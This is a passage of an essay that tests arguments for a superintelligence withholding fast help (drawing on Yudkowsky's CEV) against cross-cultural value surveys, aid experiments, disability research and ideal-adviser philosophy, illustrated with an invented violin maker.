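Schwartz and Bardi define stimulation as "excitement, novelty, and challenge in life". It ranks eighth of ten values in their first group, eighth among about 19,000 students in 54 countries, and ninth among about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56. Self-direction ranks near the top in all three groups. These rankings support one part of the case for restraint, Yudkowsky's premise that people want to steer their own lives, but count against another, the idea that they want those lives to be challenging. Achievement ranks in the middle, but here it means success by other people's standards, which is not quite what Bradford or a lone mathematician cares about.

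Even self-direction is not valued highly everywhere. Teachers and students in the black African samples rated conformity highest and gave self-direction unusually little weight, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. The data from a few of these samples were unreliable because some people found it hard to rate abstract values on a numerical scale, but the same pattern appeared in the others.

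The table has no row for rest. The questionnaire did include "inner harmony" and "detachment", the items closest to the Epicurean ideal, but Schwartz and Bardi left them out of the scores because their meaning varies across cultures. The survey therefore shows that challenge ranks low, but not that rest ranks higher. Nor does it show that people value pleasure above achievement, since the small gap between the two was not statistically significant.

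Psychologist Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues (2020) asked more directly what kind of life people want. Their study, described in Scientific American, had people in nine countries choose between a happy life, a meaningful life and a *psychologically rich* life, which is full of varied and interesting experiences that may be neither pleasant nor meaningful. The countries included the United States, Germany, Japan, India and Angola, according to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Psychologically Rich Life*. Between 49.7 and 69.9 percent of people in each country chose the happy life, and between 14.2 and 38.5 percent chose the meaningful one. The psychologically rich life came last, chosen by between 6.7 percent of people in Singapore and 16.8 percent in Germany.

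The forced choice makes these wishes look more opposed than they are. The British Psychological Society reports that when people could build an ideal life from a list of features, they took some from all three. Oishi's team also asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they most regretted and how life would have gone without it. About 28 percent of the Americans and 35 percent of the Koreans said their lives would have been psychologically richer. Looking back may make people care more about interesting experiences than they do when they choose an ideal life in the abstract. Or people may just often regret chances they did not take.

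### Why an average is not a culture's considered view

The World Values Survey, an international study that has run since 1981, asks about rest and work by name. Researchers began its eighth wave in January 2024, according to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey* page. Greek results are already out in diaNEOsis' *World Values Survey 2025* (2026), but the Greek researchers are still waiting for other countries' results to compare them with. The latest broad comparison therefore uses the seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022. King's College London's *What the world thinks about work* (2023) covers 24 countries, with at least 1,000 people in each. These seven show how much the answers vary:

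| Country | Leisure is important in my life | Work should always come first, even if it means less spare time | It would be good if people placed less importance on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 55% | 92% | 6% |
| Philippines | 61% | 72% | 61% |
| China | 71% | 82% | 25% |
| United States | 89% | 28% | 29% |
| Japan | 91% | 10% | 10% |
| Nigeria | 93% | 83% | 38% |
| Sweden | 96% | 33% | 40% |

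In a 2018 survey, three years before Luo's post, Chinese respondents were almost three times as likely as Americans to put work first, even though people in China have read the *Zhuangzi* for over two thousand years. This runs against the expectation that the West strives and the East rests.

These answers also don't show clearly what a country values. Hardly anyone in Japan thinks work should always come first, but 57 percent think it would be bad if people placed less importance on it. In the Philippines, most people think work should always come first, but most would also welcome people placing less importance on it. Either country could seem devoted to work or tired of it, depending on which question a researcher asked.

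National figures also don't show the large differences between people and over time. In Britain, 43 percent of those born before 1945 said that work should always come first, compared with 14 percent of Millennials. Thirteen years earlier, the figure for Millennials was 41 percent. If a generation's view can change this much in thirteen years, its present answer is a weak guide to what it would want after centuries of thought.

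A survey average reflects quick answers, while a culture's considered view would be what its members concluded after arguing the question properly. The *Zhuangzi* is closer to a considered view, but it doesn't represent most Chinese people, and it was written by several people who disagreed with one another, for example about drawing water from a well.

In *Leisure Beliefs and The Subjective Well-Being of Nations*, Macchia and Whillans studied about 220,000 people in 79 countries and found that people report greater well-being in countries where leisure is valued more than work. This holds in both richer and poorer countries. It may mean that leisure is good for people, or that people who are doing well find it easier to value it. Either way, the finding doesn't show that a hard-working Egyptian would change his mind if he knew about it.

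### Keeping, dissolving and spreading a tradition

Extrapolation might leave a tradition of rest unchanged, dissolve it, or spread it to people who grew up without it.

A tradition is most likely to survive when people already know where it came from and keep it anyway. Deuteronomy traces the Sabbath to slavery, and Jews who have never been slaves still observe it. Much also depends on what people would learn. If they learned for certain that there was no God, Pieper's account of leisure would lose its foundation, because he grounds leisure in worship, though many secular Jews enjoy a Friday dinner without believing that God commanded it.

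Of these preferences for rest, lying flat is the most likely to disappear on reflection. Before he became famous for it, Luo quit his factory job and cycled about 2,000 kilometers from Sichuan to Tibet, so he can't have been averse to effort. He rejected working long hours for somebody else and getting little in return. In a world without such jobs, he might have no wish to lie flat. The promise of rest for the weary similarly depends on people being weary. A critic could also say that landlords and kings have always found it convenient when poor people are content with bread and water.

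This last point is a *debunking argument*: it says a belief or wish deserves less trust because of what caused it. If it counts against valuing rest, it counts at least as much against valuing striving. Max Weber's *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905) traced the modern devotion to work partly to Calvinists who hoped that success in a calling was a sign that God had saved them. Few people devoted to work today believe this. Employers also gain more from workers who love striving than landlords gained from Epicureans. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that societies teach people to put effort into productive work and problem-solving because groups need this to survive and prosper. If machines did the productive work, groups would no longer need that effort.

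Comfort can also shape what people want. In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed data from 61 countries and concluded that wanting as much happiness as possible is typical of rich Western societies. They suggest that this ideal could take hold there because these societies developed in an unusually gentle environment, thanks partly to the Gulf Stream. If they are right, a superintelligence that made life gentle everywhere might spread the ideal to everyone. People's desire for maximum happiness would then be an effect of the machine's help and would not prove that they had wanted it all along.

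Scarcity, hierarchy and comfort can each explain some wishes, so explaining a wish isn't enough to decide whether to discard it. A fairer test is whether someone would still have the wish after learning the explanation and no longer needing the wish for its old purpose. Van Doorn's wish to do mathematics passes this test, but Alon's wish to solve Erdős problems does not. Presumably some wishes for rest would pass and others would fail.

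The LessWrong post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* argues that extrapolating people's values is a confused idea. A hunter-gatherer who wants to be chief might, in other circumstances, have become a vegetarian mathematician, and the post denies that either set of values is what he "really" wants. On this view, extrapolating a culture of rest replaces it with another culture. One commenter answers that the wiser versions of people are supposed to say what their present selves should want, not what they want for themselves, much as someone can recommend a film they have no desire to see again. A Sabbath-keeper's extrapolated self might have lost interest in the Sabbath and still advise the superintelligence not to interfere with it.

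Another commenter imagines people designing a utopia for dogs and removing the dogs' urge to dominate one another, and guesses that the dogs would not complain afterward. Somebody replies that not complaining is different from choosing willingly. The same caution applies to spreading or dissolving a human tradition. If a machine raised a generation without the Sabbath, hardly any of them would miss it, but we could not infer from that whether their grandparents would have agreed to give it up.

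### Growing up together with people who argue

CEV's clause about growing up farther together could favor cultures whose members argue the most. Tsai, Miao and colleagues (2007) ran a survey and three experiments on why Americans value excitement more than Chinese people do, and trace the difference to people's goals when dealing with others. People who aim to influence others value excitement more, and people who aim to adjust to others value calm more. If the two groups grew up together, those who adjust would do most of the changing. Excitement could then prevail because the people who value it push harder, even if calm is better.

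There is a little evidence about people who grow up with both ideals. Tsai, Louie and Chen (2007) describe research on Chinese American students who felt at home in both cultures. These students valued excitement more than Hong Kong Chinese students did and calm more than European American students did, so they seem to have gained one ideal without losing the other. But they were a minority in the United States, and the research does not show whether their European American classmates learned to value calm from them, as growing up together ought to involve.

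People can also love argument without loving striving. Rabbis have argued about the Sabbath for two thousand years and still stop work every Friday evening. Epicurus advised his followers to live unnoticed, yet he is said to have written about 300 scrolls. The gardener wins his exchange with Zigong, a trained debater, by giving a short, angry reply and going back to his gardening.

A designer could also check for the problem by running the extrapolation several times and varying who speaks first, who speaks most and how readily people give way. If people came to prefer calm in some runs and excitement in others, the result would have a lot of what Yudkowsky calls spread, and the machine would have little reason to act on it. If they came to value the same things however the conversation went, it would be much harder to argue that the loudest culture had talked the others into its values.

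## What people in hardship say and choose

It seems mostly true that people who suffer now want relief before anything else, and both sides tend to assume it. Critics of restraint rely on this assumption, and Yudkowsky and Soares grant it when they agree that a cure should come today. But some very poor people want work badly enough to do it without pay, and many disabled people don't want the help that others think they need.

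### Counting the neighbors

In late 2017, about 780,000 Rohingya fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar and settled in camps in Bangladesh, where they have no legal right to work. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, describe an experiment with 745 of these refugees, aged 18 to 45. Only 11 percent had worked in the previous month, and 78 percent qualified as depressed on a standard questionnaire. The researchers randomly assigned 149 blocks of the camps to three groups for eight weeks:

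| Group | What people did | Average weekly pay | Change in well-being relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Answered a short weekly survey | 50 taka ($0.60) | – |
| Cash | Answered the same survey | 450 taka ($5.30) | +0.06 |
| Work | Answered the survey and worked about three days a week | 450 taka ($5.30) | +0.21 |

The job took about two and a half hours a day. Four times a day, workers walked around their block and marked on a picture sheet what fifteen of their neighbors were doing, such as napping or sitting at a tea stall. The researchers told the workers that aid organizations needed the information to plan services.

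The well-being index combines seven measures, including depression, stress, self-worth and a sense of control over one's life. The gain from cash alone was too small to distinguish from zero. Work reduced depression by 0.24 standard deviations, while a year of weekly counseling for Rohingya mothers in the camps had reduced it by 0.15. The workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, and people can't easily raise those scores just to please an employer.

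When the eight weeks were over, the researchers unexpectedly offered the workers one more week and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. About 70 percent were willing to work for nothing (the abstract gives 66 percent). The researchers then offered these people 200 taka, about as much as the average participant had saved before the study, to answer a brief survey instead. Most still chose the unpaid work, and they made up 55 percent of all the workers.

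This is probably the best evidence against the idea that only comfortable people care about having something to do. But the researchers recruited only refugees who said they were able and willing to work for two months, and women took part only if their husbands allowed it. The sample therefore excluded anyone who was too ill to work or preferred to rest.

More importantly, the work came on top of relief. The refugees continued to receive rice, lentils and oil from the World Food Programme, and 450 taka a week at least doubled what they could consume. The workers had already earned about 3,600 taka when they turned down 200. To test whether people want help withheld so that they can have the satisfaction of providing for themselves, the researchers would have had to stop some refugees' rations. No ethics committee would allow this, and nothing in the results suggests that the refugees would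 have chosen it.

The job also posed little challenge. Workers made many mistakes at first, but by the third week only about 5 percent were still making any. Escaping boredom doesn't seem to explain the benefit either, since people who had been more idle beforehand gained no more than the others. Hussam and colleagues find the most support for the idea that workers felt more valuable to their families. Men ranked themselves higher within the family when they worked and lower when they received only cash. Their depression scores improved much more with work than women's did and got slightly worse with cash, while women's improved modestly with either.

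If the men felt better because they were providing for their families, a superintelligence that provided for everyone could take that role away from them. This would be a real drawback of fast help, and hobbies might not make up for it. Hussam and colleagues point out that the refugees could have organized a similar activity themselves but had not, which suggests that having an employer who wants the work matters. It is unclear whether the job would have helped if the workers had known that a machine already had all the information. But keeping families poor so that fathers can support them, like keeping people ill so that nurses can look after them, makes some people suffer to give others a purpose.

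According to PIDE's *The Psychosocial Value Of Employment Evidence From The Rohingya Refugee Camps*, a report on a talk by Reshmaan Hussam, when refugees are asked what would help them, they answer, "help us go back home and give us work." If a superintelligence could make it safe for them to return but left the problem to human diplomats, it would be refusing their first request, and their wish for work would not justify that refusal.

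### Hungry people who learn something

The psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed that people's needs form a hierarchy, with food and safety at the bottom and self-fulfillment at the top. On a strict reading, challenge means little to people until they have enough to eat. Louis Tay and Ed Diener tested this in *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), using Gallup World Poll answers from 60,865 people in 123 countries. Respondents said whether they had enough money for food and shelter, felt safe, had others to rely on and felt respected. They also answered questions about *mastery*, such as learning something new or doing what they do best, and *autonomy*, such as choosing how to spend their time.

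Tay and Diener found that people's ratings of their lives as a whole depended most on whether they had met their basic needs. Everyday good feelings depended more on company and respect. But the link between meeting one need and feeling better was largely the same whether or not people had met their other needs. A hungry person who is learning something therefore tends to be better off than an equally hungry person who is not. Diener told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people can report self-actualization even when their basic needs are not fully met.

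So people who are short of food can enjoy mastery too, and an aid agency that offers only food is leaving something out. But the finding doesn't support withholding food. If the benefits are largely independent, feeding people does not make learning less valuable to them, and they can have both. The study is a survey, so cheerful people may simply be more inclined to learn things. Learning something new is also much easier than what Bradford counts as an achievement.

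### A child's life or cash

Even if relief comes first, it can take more than one form. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* reports how more than 1,800 people with low incomes in Ghana and Kenya weighed saving lives against extra income. GiveWell, which compares charities, wanted to know because its staff had been relying on their own judgments. The researchers asked people what they would pay to reduce a risk of death. They also asked them to imagine choosing for their community between a program that saved lives and one that gave out cash.

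GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* gives central estimates of $65,906 for the value of averting the death of a child under five and $40,721 for anyone older. These were 4.9 and 1.7 times the median values among GiveWell's staff. Many respondents argued that a child might go on to achieve a great deal, or that no amount of money is worth a life. About 38 percent always chose the program that saved children over the one that gave cash, even when the cash reached $10 million.

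GiveWell warns that some people may have given the answer that would make them look good, and that questions about small risks are hard to understand. In 2025, researchers tried to get more reliable answers in pilot studies in Kenya and India, for example by giving people time to think. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that the Kenyan answers were much the same as six years earlier. About a quarter of respondents chose saving one more child over any number of cash payments. This preference persisted when people had a little more time to think, though that is only a very small step toward full reflection.

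These people were choosing between two kinds of aid, and nobody asked them whether a cure should wait so that African researchers could discover it. Still, if someone would not give up a child's life for $10 million in payments to other people, it is hard to believe they would give it up for pride in a local laboratory.

The longer interviews in IDinsight's *Beneficiary Profiles* (2019) give a better sense of what people hope for. James, a farmer in Ghana with a large household to feed, would like money to hire laborers to weed. He thinks the worst possible life is one with nobody to help you, and he mentions a woman in his village who has to weed alone even though she struggles to bend down. James has had plenty of opportunity for the self-reliance that Yudkowsky admires in our ancestors, who made their own flutes.

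Tabitha, in Kenya, has had liver cirrhosis since 2016 and cannot work. Her tablets cost five cents each, and in the month before her interview she was very sick for three weeks because she couldn't afford them. When asked what she would need for a good life, she said better health. But she did not think comfort was enough. She said a life could be worse than death even near the top of the ladder scale people used to rate their lives, and gave the example of a woman whose rich husband cheats on her.

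The survey also shows that what people want can differ from what would make them more satisfied. On average, people rated their lives at 2.8 out of 10. When they described better and worse lives, they talked far more often about money and possessions than about health, but they put a very high value on preventing deaths. IDinsight notes that income appears more important when judged by people's satisfaction than by their choices. A superintelligence that maximized life satisfaction might therefore give people cash when they would rather it saved children's lives.

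### Twelve years of basic income

The charity GiveDirectly is running an experiment in Kenya that is a little like Yudkowsky's story of the bored peasant, though nobody has tested the story itself. In 44 villages, it is paying every adult $0.75 a day for 12 years, which is enough for the most basic needs. Adults in 80 other villages received the same payments for two years, those in another 71 got about $500 at once, and 100 villages received nothing. A survey before the payments started found that 85 percent of households had gone hungry at some point in the previous year.

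Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) found in *Universal Basic Income* that after almost two years, people with the 12-year income were working about as much as people in the villages without payments. But they spent fewer hours working for wages on farms and more hours working for themselves outside farming. The number of non-farm businesses rose by 25 percent, with most of the growth in retail. People also had fewer symptoms of depression.

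These people tried something new without anyone having to withhold anything from them. Running a shop is at least as challenging as weeding another farmer's field, and the income made it easier to take on. This supports giving relief first, but it doesn't show what people would do if they were rich, because people receiving $0.75 a day still have a strong reason to earn more. The Americans who received $1,000 a month from OpenResearch did work slightly less.

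The cash also did more for people's mood than it did in the Rohingya camps. The two experiments differed in many ways, including how long the payments lasted, but one plausible reason is that Kenyan villagers could use the money to start a business, whereas the refugees weren't legally allowed to work. If so, relief is worth more to people who are free to do something with it.

The 12-year income reduced people's sense of control over their lives, a result more encouraging for defenders of restraint. Banerjee and colleagues call this puzzling, and write that the income seems to disempower households "even as it makes them happier". In the camps, by contrast, paid work made people feel more in control.

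These payments were flat, yet people still felt that less was up to them, which is a problem for the view that a flat payment leaves people in charge of their own lives. Perhaps they were right in that a larger share of their income now came from a charity on another continent. People who, on reflection, cared a great deal about controlling their own lives might count this against the payments, but they would have to care about it more than about food and freedom from depression. The sense of control is also only one of many measures in the study. It would be interesting to know whether the sense of control recovers before the payments end.

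### When others see a harm and the person does not

Poor people nearly always agree with outsiders that they would be better off with more money. Agreement is less common about disability. In 1999, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger published interviews with 153 disabled people. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* recounts that 54.3 percent of those with moderate to serious disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger used the term *disability paradox* for the contrast between such answers and what outsiders expect. An earlier study by the stroke paper's research team found that over 70 percent of stroke survivors rated their health as good or excellent, though most still had some disability.

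Perhaps disabled people use the scale differently, so that "good" means good for someone in their condition. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, a paper on people with severe brain injuries, accepts that this happens but argues that it cannot be the main explanation. Healthy people are also bad at imagining disability. They think about what would change, such as being unable to climb stairs, and forget what would stay the same, such as their friends and the music they like. They also underestimate how well people adapt.

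In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that a physical disability does not by itself make someone worse off, only different, although it can be bad for particular people and society often makes it much harder to live with. Many Deaf people who use sign language see themselves as members of a linguistic minority and have no wish to hear. They would not regard it as relief if a superintelligence gave everyone hearing overnight.

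This objection is to fast help that misidentifies the harm, and it has little to do with a love of challenge. Deaf people who are happy as they are don't value deafness for the difficulty it causes. Many of them want captions and interpreters everywhere as soon as possible, just as wheelchair users want ramps. A superintelligence that left such barriers in place to build character would misunderstand them even more than one that tried to cure them.

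Offering a cure that people can refuse works well for an adult who wants to stay as she is, but less well for a community. If most hearing parents accept the cure for their deaf children, fewer people will sign, and a Deaf woman who refused it will have fewer people to talk to. Yudkowsky worries that an easy way out can affect even those who never take it, and this worry seems more convincing here than for most challenges.

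Severe pain is different. *The silver linings of Parkinson's disease* notes that people in Albrecht and Devlieger's study who rated their lives less favorably often reported pain and fatigue. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with ALS (a disease that gradually paralyzes them) who live with a feeding tube, offers a possible explanation. It argues that people asked about their quality of life describe the good things they still experience. They can get used to a disability and still enjoy a meal or a visit, but constant pain, exhaustion and being unable to communicate interfere with the good experiences themselves.

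If this is right, the disability paradox gives no reason to think that people get used to agony. Interviews may also make severe illness look better than it is, because the sickest people are the least able to take part. Nor does everyone adapt to disability. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, which follows disabled Australians, cites research in which people's well-being fell after they became disabled and, for some, stayed lower in the long term.

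### Getting used to too little

Someone who says she is content may have a good life, or she may have stopped expecting a better one. In the second case, her wish to leave things as they are is an *adaptive preference*, one shaped by getting used to poor options.

The economist Amartya Sen often used a survey from Singur, near Calcutta, to show how misleading contentment can be. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, 48.5 percent of widowers there said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of widows, who were among the most deprived people in Bengal. Sen concluded that people who have gone without for a long time learn to make the best of it, so asking how satisfied they are will miss much of what they lack.

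Martha Nussbaum makes a similar argument in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes Jayamma, who spent decades carrying bricks at a kiln in Kerala. Women there earned less than men and never got the better jobs, but Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum does not think justice should depend on whether Jayamma complains. She proposes a list of *capabilities*, such as health, bodily safety and some control over one's surroundings, that everyone should have. People need not use them, but they should have the choice, which a person who is fasting has and a starving person lacks. By this standard, a superintelligence should make treatment available even to people who have never asked for it, and should let them refuse it.

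It is easy to call any wish adaptive if one dislikes it. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader worries that development workers will treat poor women as if they could not think for themselves. She points out that a woman who puts up with a bad arrangement may be bargaining sensibly, because the alternatives are worse. She calls a preference *inappropriately adaptive* if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, if it formed under conditions bad for flourishing, and if the person might change it after thinking it over and living under better conditions.

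Khader's last condition closely resembles extrapolated volition, but she adds that knowing more may not be enough, a point missing from the story of Fred and the boxes. Jayamma might have to work somewhere that promotes women before she can tell whether she minds being passed over. For the same reason, a superintelligence might have to improve people's lives before it could find out what they want.

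The Rohingya who worked for nothing had been driven from their homes and had almost nothing else to do, so their eagerness to count neighbors could well be an adaptation to those conditions. In a safe village with land to farm, most of them would probably lose interest in counting people at tea stalls, but they might still want to do something useful. In Kenya, where conditions did improve, people cut back on wage labor but worked as much overall as before.

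Disabled people's contentment is harder to dismiss. Many became disabled as adults, so they know both ways of living, unlike the healthy people who pity them. Barnes also objects that explaining away their testimony as adaptation assumes that disability is bad, which is the point in dispute. If a blind woman with a good job and plenty of friends turned down a safe, free cure, it would be very odd to insist that she had merely got used to poor options. That explanation would be more plausible for someone who had never had a doctor and thought her constant cough was normal.

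A defender of restraint could make the opposite mistake and dismiss a plea for relief as shortsighted, arguing that the sufferer thinks she wants an easy life but will miss the struggle once it is over. Adaptive preferences do little to support this argument, because people who adapt to hardship usually ask for too little. The widows of Singur, for example, complained less than they had reason to. Tabitha had been ill for about three years, long enough to get used to it, and she still asked for better health.

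Hardship may well exaggerate pleas for permanent relief. A man who works 14 hours a day may sincerely wish never to work again, and this wish could be as much a product of his circumstances as Jayamma's silence was of hers. Pain can also distort people's judgment about what they want in the long run. But "never again" is the part of his wish most likely to be wrong, and a superintelligence does not have to decide about that while he is exhausted. It can let him rest for as long as he likes and then ask him again.

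## What more knowledge and reflection would do to the wish

A man who has rested for as long as he likes may well change his answer, but rest is only one of the changes CEV would make to him. He would also know more, think for longer, come closer to his own ideals and live among others who had done the same. Any of these changes could alter what he wants from a superintelligence, and some might make him want challenges while others make him want relief.

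### One violin maker and four clauses

Marta, an invented woman of 45, makes violins. She also has Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut that gives her weeks of cramps and exhaustion, followed by months when she feels fairly well. A superintelligence could cure her this week, or leave researchers to find the cure in twenty years. It could also make a better violin than hers in an afternoon and explain why it sounds better. At present, Marta wants the cure but would like the superintelligence to leave her violin making alone. The rest of this example is analysis, not evidence, since nobody has extrapolated a real person's wishes.

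If Marta *knew more*, she would know what twenty more years of Crohn's disease would be like for her and for the millions of other people who have it. Even if she has accepted her own illness, their pain is a reason to want the cure now. She might also learn how many talented children give up because they can't afford a decent violin, which counts against keeping the machine out of violin making. But she might learn that violin makers who get all the answers at once soon lose interest in the work.

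Knowing that the machine exists could be enough to spoil Marta's curiosity. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* raises the concern that once a machine could answer every question, people would remain ignorant only because humanity had decided to work things out for itself, and discoveries would be worth less. If so, the machine could not protect this part of Marta's work by holding back answers. One commenter replies that the machine could refuse some requests, whatever people wanted. Marta would then know that the answer she was looking for was being kept from her.

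If Marta *thought faster*, she might find a flaw in some of her own reasoning. She has always told herself that being ill made her patient, and that patience made her a good violin maker. She may realize that she can keep the patience without the illness. Yudkowsky's clause also covers thinking smarter. A much cleverer Marta might find violin making as easy as tying her shoes, and would have to look for something harder. She might then want the machine to leave unsolved some problems that the real Marta has never heard of.

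The effect of the clause about being *more the people we wished we were* depends on which of Marta's wishes about herself the machine follows. She wishes she were more industrious, because she has three unfinished violins on the shelf, and if she were, she might want the machine to leave her more to do. She also wishes she were less envious of better makers, and without the envy she might be delighted by the machine's violins. She would like to be kinder too, which would make it harder for her to ask other patients to wait.

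If she had *grown up farther together* with other people, she would have argued with researchers who want to find the cure and with patients much sicker than she is. She might come to care more about the tradition of violin making, with its masters and apprentices, than about any particular instrument. But she would also have spent years with musicians who only want a violin that sounds good, and with people who have never wanted to make anything.

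It is easy to imagine reflection changing Marta's mind about her workshop in either direction, but much harder to imagine a kinder and better-informed Marta who would leave millions of people ill. She would have to come to care more about humankind's own achievements than about the patients, which is far from what she values now.

Yudkowsky's rule that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about has an awkward result for such distant wishes. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, he thinks that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. By this rule, an incomprehensible future Marta could block a cure more easily than she could order one. This is sensible if she has seen a danger in the cure, but much less so if she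 has only come to like hardship.

### Advice from someone who knows everything

Philosophers worked on a similar idea long before CEV. *Ideal adviser theories* say that what is good for a person is what an ideal version of that person would advise. They rely on the ideal version's advice rather than what it would want for itself, because it often has no use for things the actual person needs. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up when it starts. A fully informed version of this person would already know the time and so have no wish to look it up.

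Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986) avoids this problem by defining a person's good as "what he would want himself to want" if he were fully and vividly informed about his situation and made no errors in reasoning. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton describes a traveler, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk is hard to digest in his condition. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

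Marta's ideal adviser would know everything about the violin and so have no curiosity left about it. But she could still want Marta to discover some of it for herself, as someone might lend a friend a detective novel without revealing the murderer. Or she might think that Marta had already wasted enough years studying varnish and want her to be told the answers. Full knowledge therefore need not eliminate the wish for restraint or support it.

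Ideal adviser theories are usually meant to explain what makes something good for a person, so a single clear counterexample can refute them. CEV uses extrapolation only to estimate what people value, and the LessWrong post points out that it can therefore tolerate some mistakes. An adviser who occasionally misjudged which hobby would suit Marta might still be good enough.

### Comparing lives by forgetting them

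To advise Marta well, her ideal self would have to compare all the lives open to her, with and without the disease, as a violin maker, as a teacher, and perhaps as someone who listens to music all day and makes nothing. The philosopher David Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that this is unworkable, because a person has to live some lives to judge them, and living one life can make it impossible to experience another properly. In his best-known example, someone who remembers many kisses cannot find out what a first kiss would be like for a person who has never kissed anyone.

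Similarly, an adviser who remembers making ten thousand violins could not feel what Marta felt when her first one sounded right. The adviser might also have trouble judging relief, because after centuries of good health she could hardly experience a morning without cramps as Marta does after three bad weeks.

Forgetting might help, since the ideal Marta could live one life, forget it, live the next, and get every memory back at the end. Sobel replies that the Marta who remembers everything has an outlook that none of the earlier Martas had, so she may misjudge the lives she recalls, like a concert violinist who cringes at a recording that thrilled her when she was twelve. The process might also drive her mad. Since people change over time, there would be many ideal Martas who gave conflicting advice. And an adviser who had known perfection might conclude that the real Marta would be better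 off dead.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea it takes from Bostrom. The machine would extrapolate many versions of Marta, from different moments in her life and along different paths, and let them vote and bargain. No member would have to live more than one life or forget anything, but none would know all the lives either, so a Marta who had never touched a violin would vote on whether learning the violin was worth the effort. The result could also depend on how many members had spent their lives striving and how many had spent them at rest. One commenter fears that each member would argue for whatever made the real Marta most like that member.

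In a comment on the same post, Yudkowsky gives a different reply. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think it was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want an adviser to treat this as a reason to give it to him. He wants the adviser to know how strongly he would crave it and to judge that future by his current values, including his values about acquiring new desires. This seems right, and it applies to both sides. A life of perfect comfort might be so pleasant that nobody who lived it would agree to leave, and a life of struggle might leave people unable to enjoy anything else. Neither would show that Marta should want that life today.

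He also suspects that the advice to die comes from a well-known bias, the tendency to feel losses about twice as strongly as gains of the same size. An adviser who compared Marta's life with her own would see a terrible loss, but if she judged the outcomes directly, she would see that Marta could still gain a great deal from being cured.

The simplest answer to Sobel is that a judge can be useful without being perfect. In the comments on *Against utilitarianism*, another LessWrong post, someone imagines Alice spending a day reading a good book while angry baboons beat Bob up. We can tell that Alice has the better day without an amnesia procedure. The post's author replies that anyone can see that a one-line computer program will stop, although no method can tell this for every program. Both points are fair. Comparing Marta's life with and without cramps is much like comparing Alice's day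 with Bob's, but comparing a life of making violins with a life of listening to them is far harder, and perhaps no judge could settle it. Sobel's argument therefore gives us more reason to doubt predictions about what healthy, comfortable people would want than to doubt that sick people would want a cure.

### Why Marta should listen

Even if the adviser is competent, it isn't obvious why her verdict should count. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch compares improving a person's wishes with putting a new battery in a watch. The battery is worth changing because the watch is supposed to show the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be correct and there would be nothing to fix. Similarly, if Marta's wishes make things good for her, it is unclear why anyone should improve them first. Improving them makes sense if some things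 are good for her whatever she wishes, but most ideal adviser theorists want to avoid saying this.

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) defends improving people's wishes, despite his own objections. A person who wants to know which ice cream she likes best will clean her palate between flavors, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order. These precautions make sense even though nobody knows in advance which flavor will win, because they let her taste what each one is like. In the same way, if Marta wants a life of ease without knowing what such a life is like, her wish is partly for something she has imagined. Enoch was not convinced and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

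Sobel's answer supports some of CEV's clauses better than others. It is a good reason to let Marta find out what ten years of ease are like before she decides whether she wants them. But it doesn't justify making her more industrious or less envious, since that would change her character rather than add to what she knows.

Connie Rosati raises another objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). According to a review by Norlin (1995), she thinks a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. A fully informed Marta might care about very different things, and Marta could reasonably ask why those things should matter to her. Rosati also objects that full information accounts identify people with their current motives, although people can have ideals that conflict with their motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully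 informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among her motives, so these accounts can include them. CEV explicitly takes into account what kind of person Marta wishes she were.

But Marta may not have a single ideal. She admires both the tireless master who trained her and an aunt who spent every summer sitting in the garden. The order in which the extrapolation gives her the same experiences could change what she ends up wanting. If she starts with ten years in the master's workshop, she may come to see the garden as a waste, but if she starts with ten years in the garden, she may see the workshop as a nervous habit.

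A single correct way to reflect would help, but every way of choosing one has problems. The machine could give Marta all the facts, but a mind large enough to hold them would be more like a god's than a violin maker's, and the facts still wouldn't settle how to weigh rest against achievement. It could let Marta choose a method of reflection herself, but she might choose badly, for example by refusing to hear any argument against hard work. Or it could let an improved Marta choose, but somebody must first decide how to improve her. Her later approval wouldn't prove that the method was a good one, because very different methods can each leave people glad they used them.

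The philosopher Alex Horne considers letting a person's possible ideal selves decide democratically, or having them act as trustees. He concludes that people are completely free to choose which ideal self to give authority to. If he is right, there may be no fact about whether Marta would, on reflection, want a machine in her workshop until she decides what sort of reflection she trusts. This would seriously undermine confident predictions that people would want restraint, or that they would want a machine to do everything. It would do less to undermine the prediction that Marta would want the cure, because nearly all her plausible ideal selves would want it.

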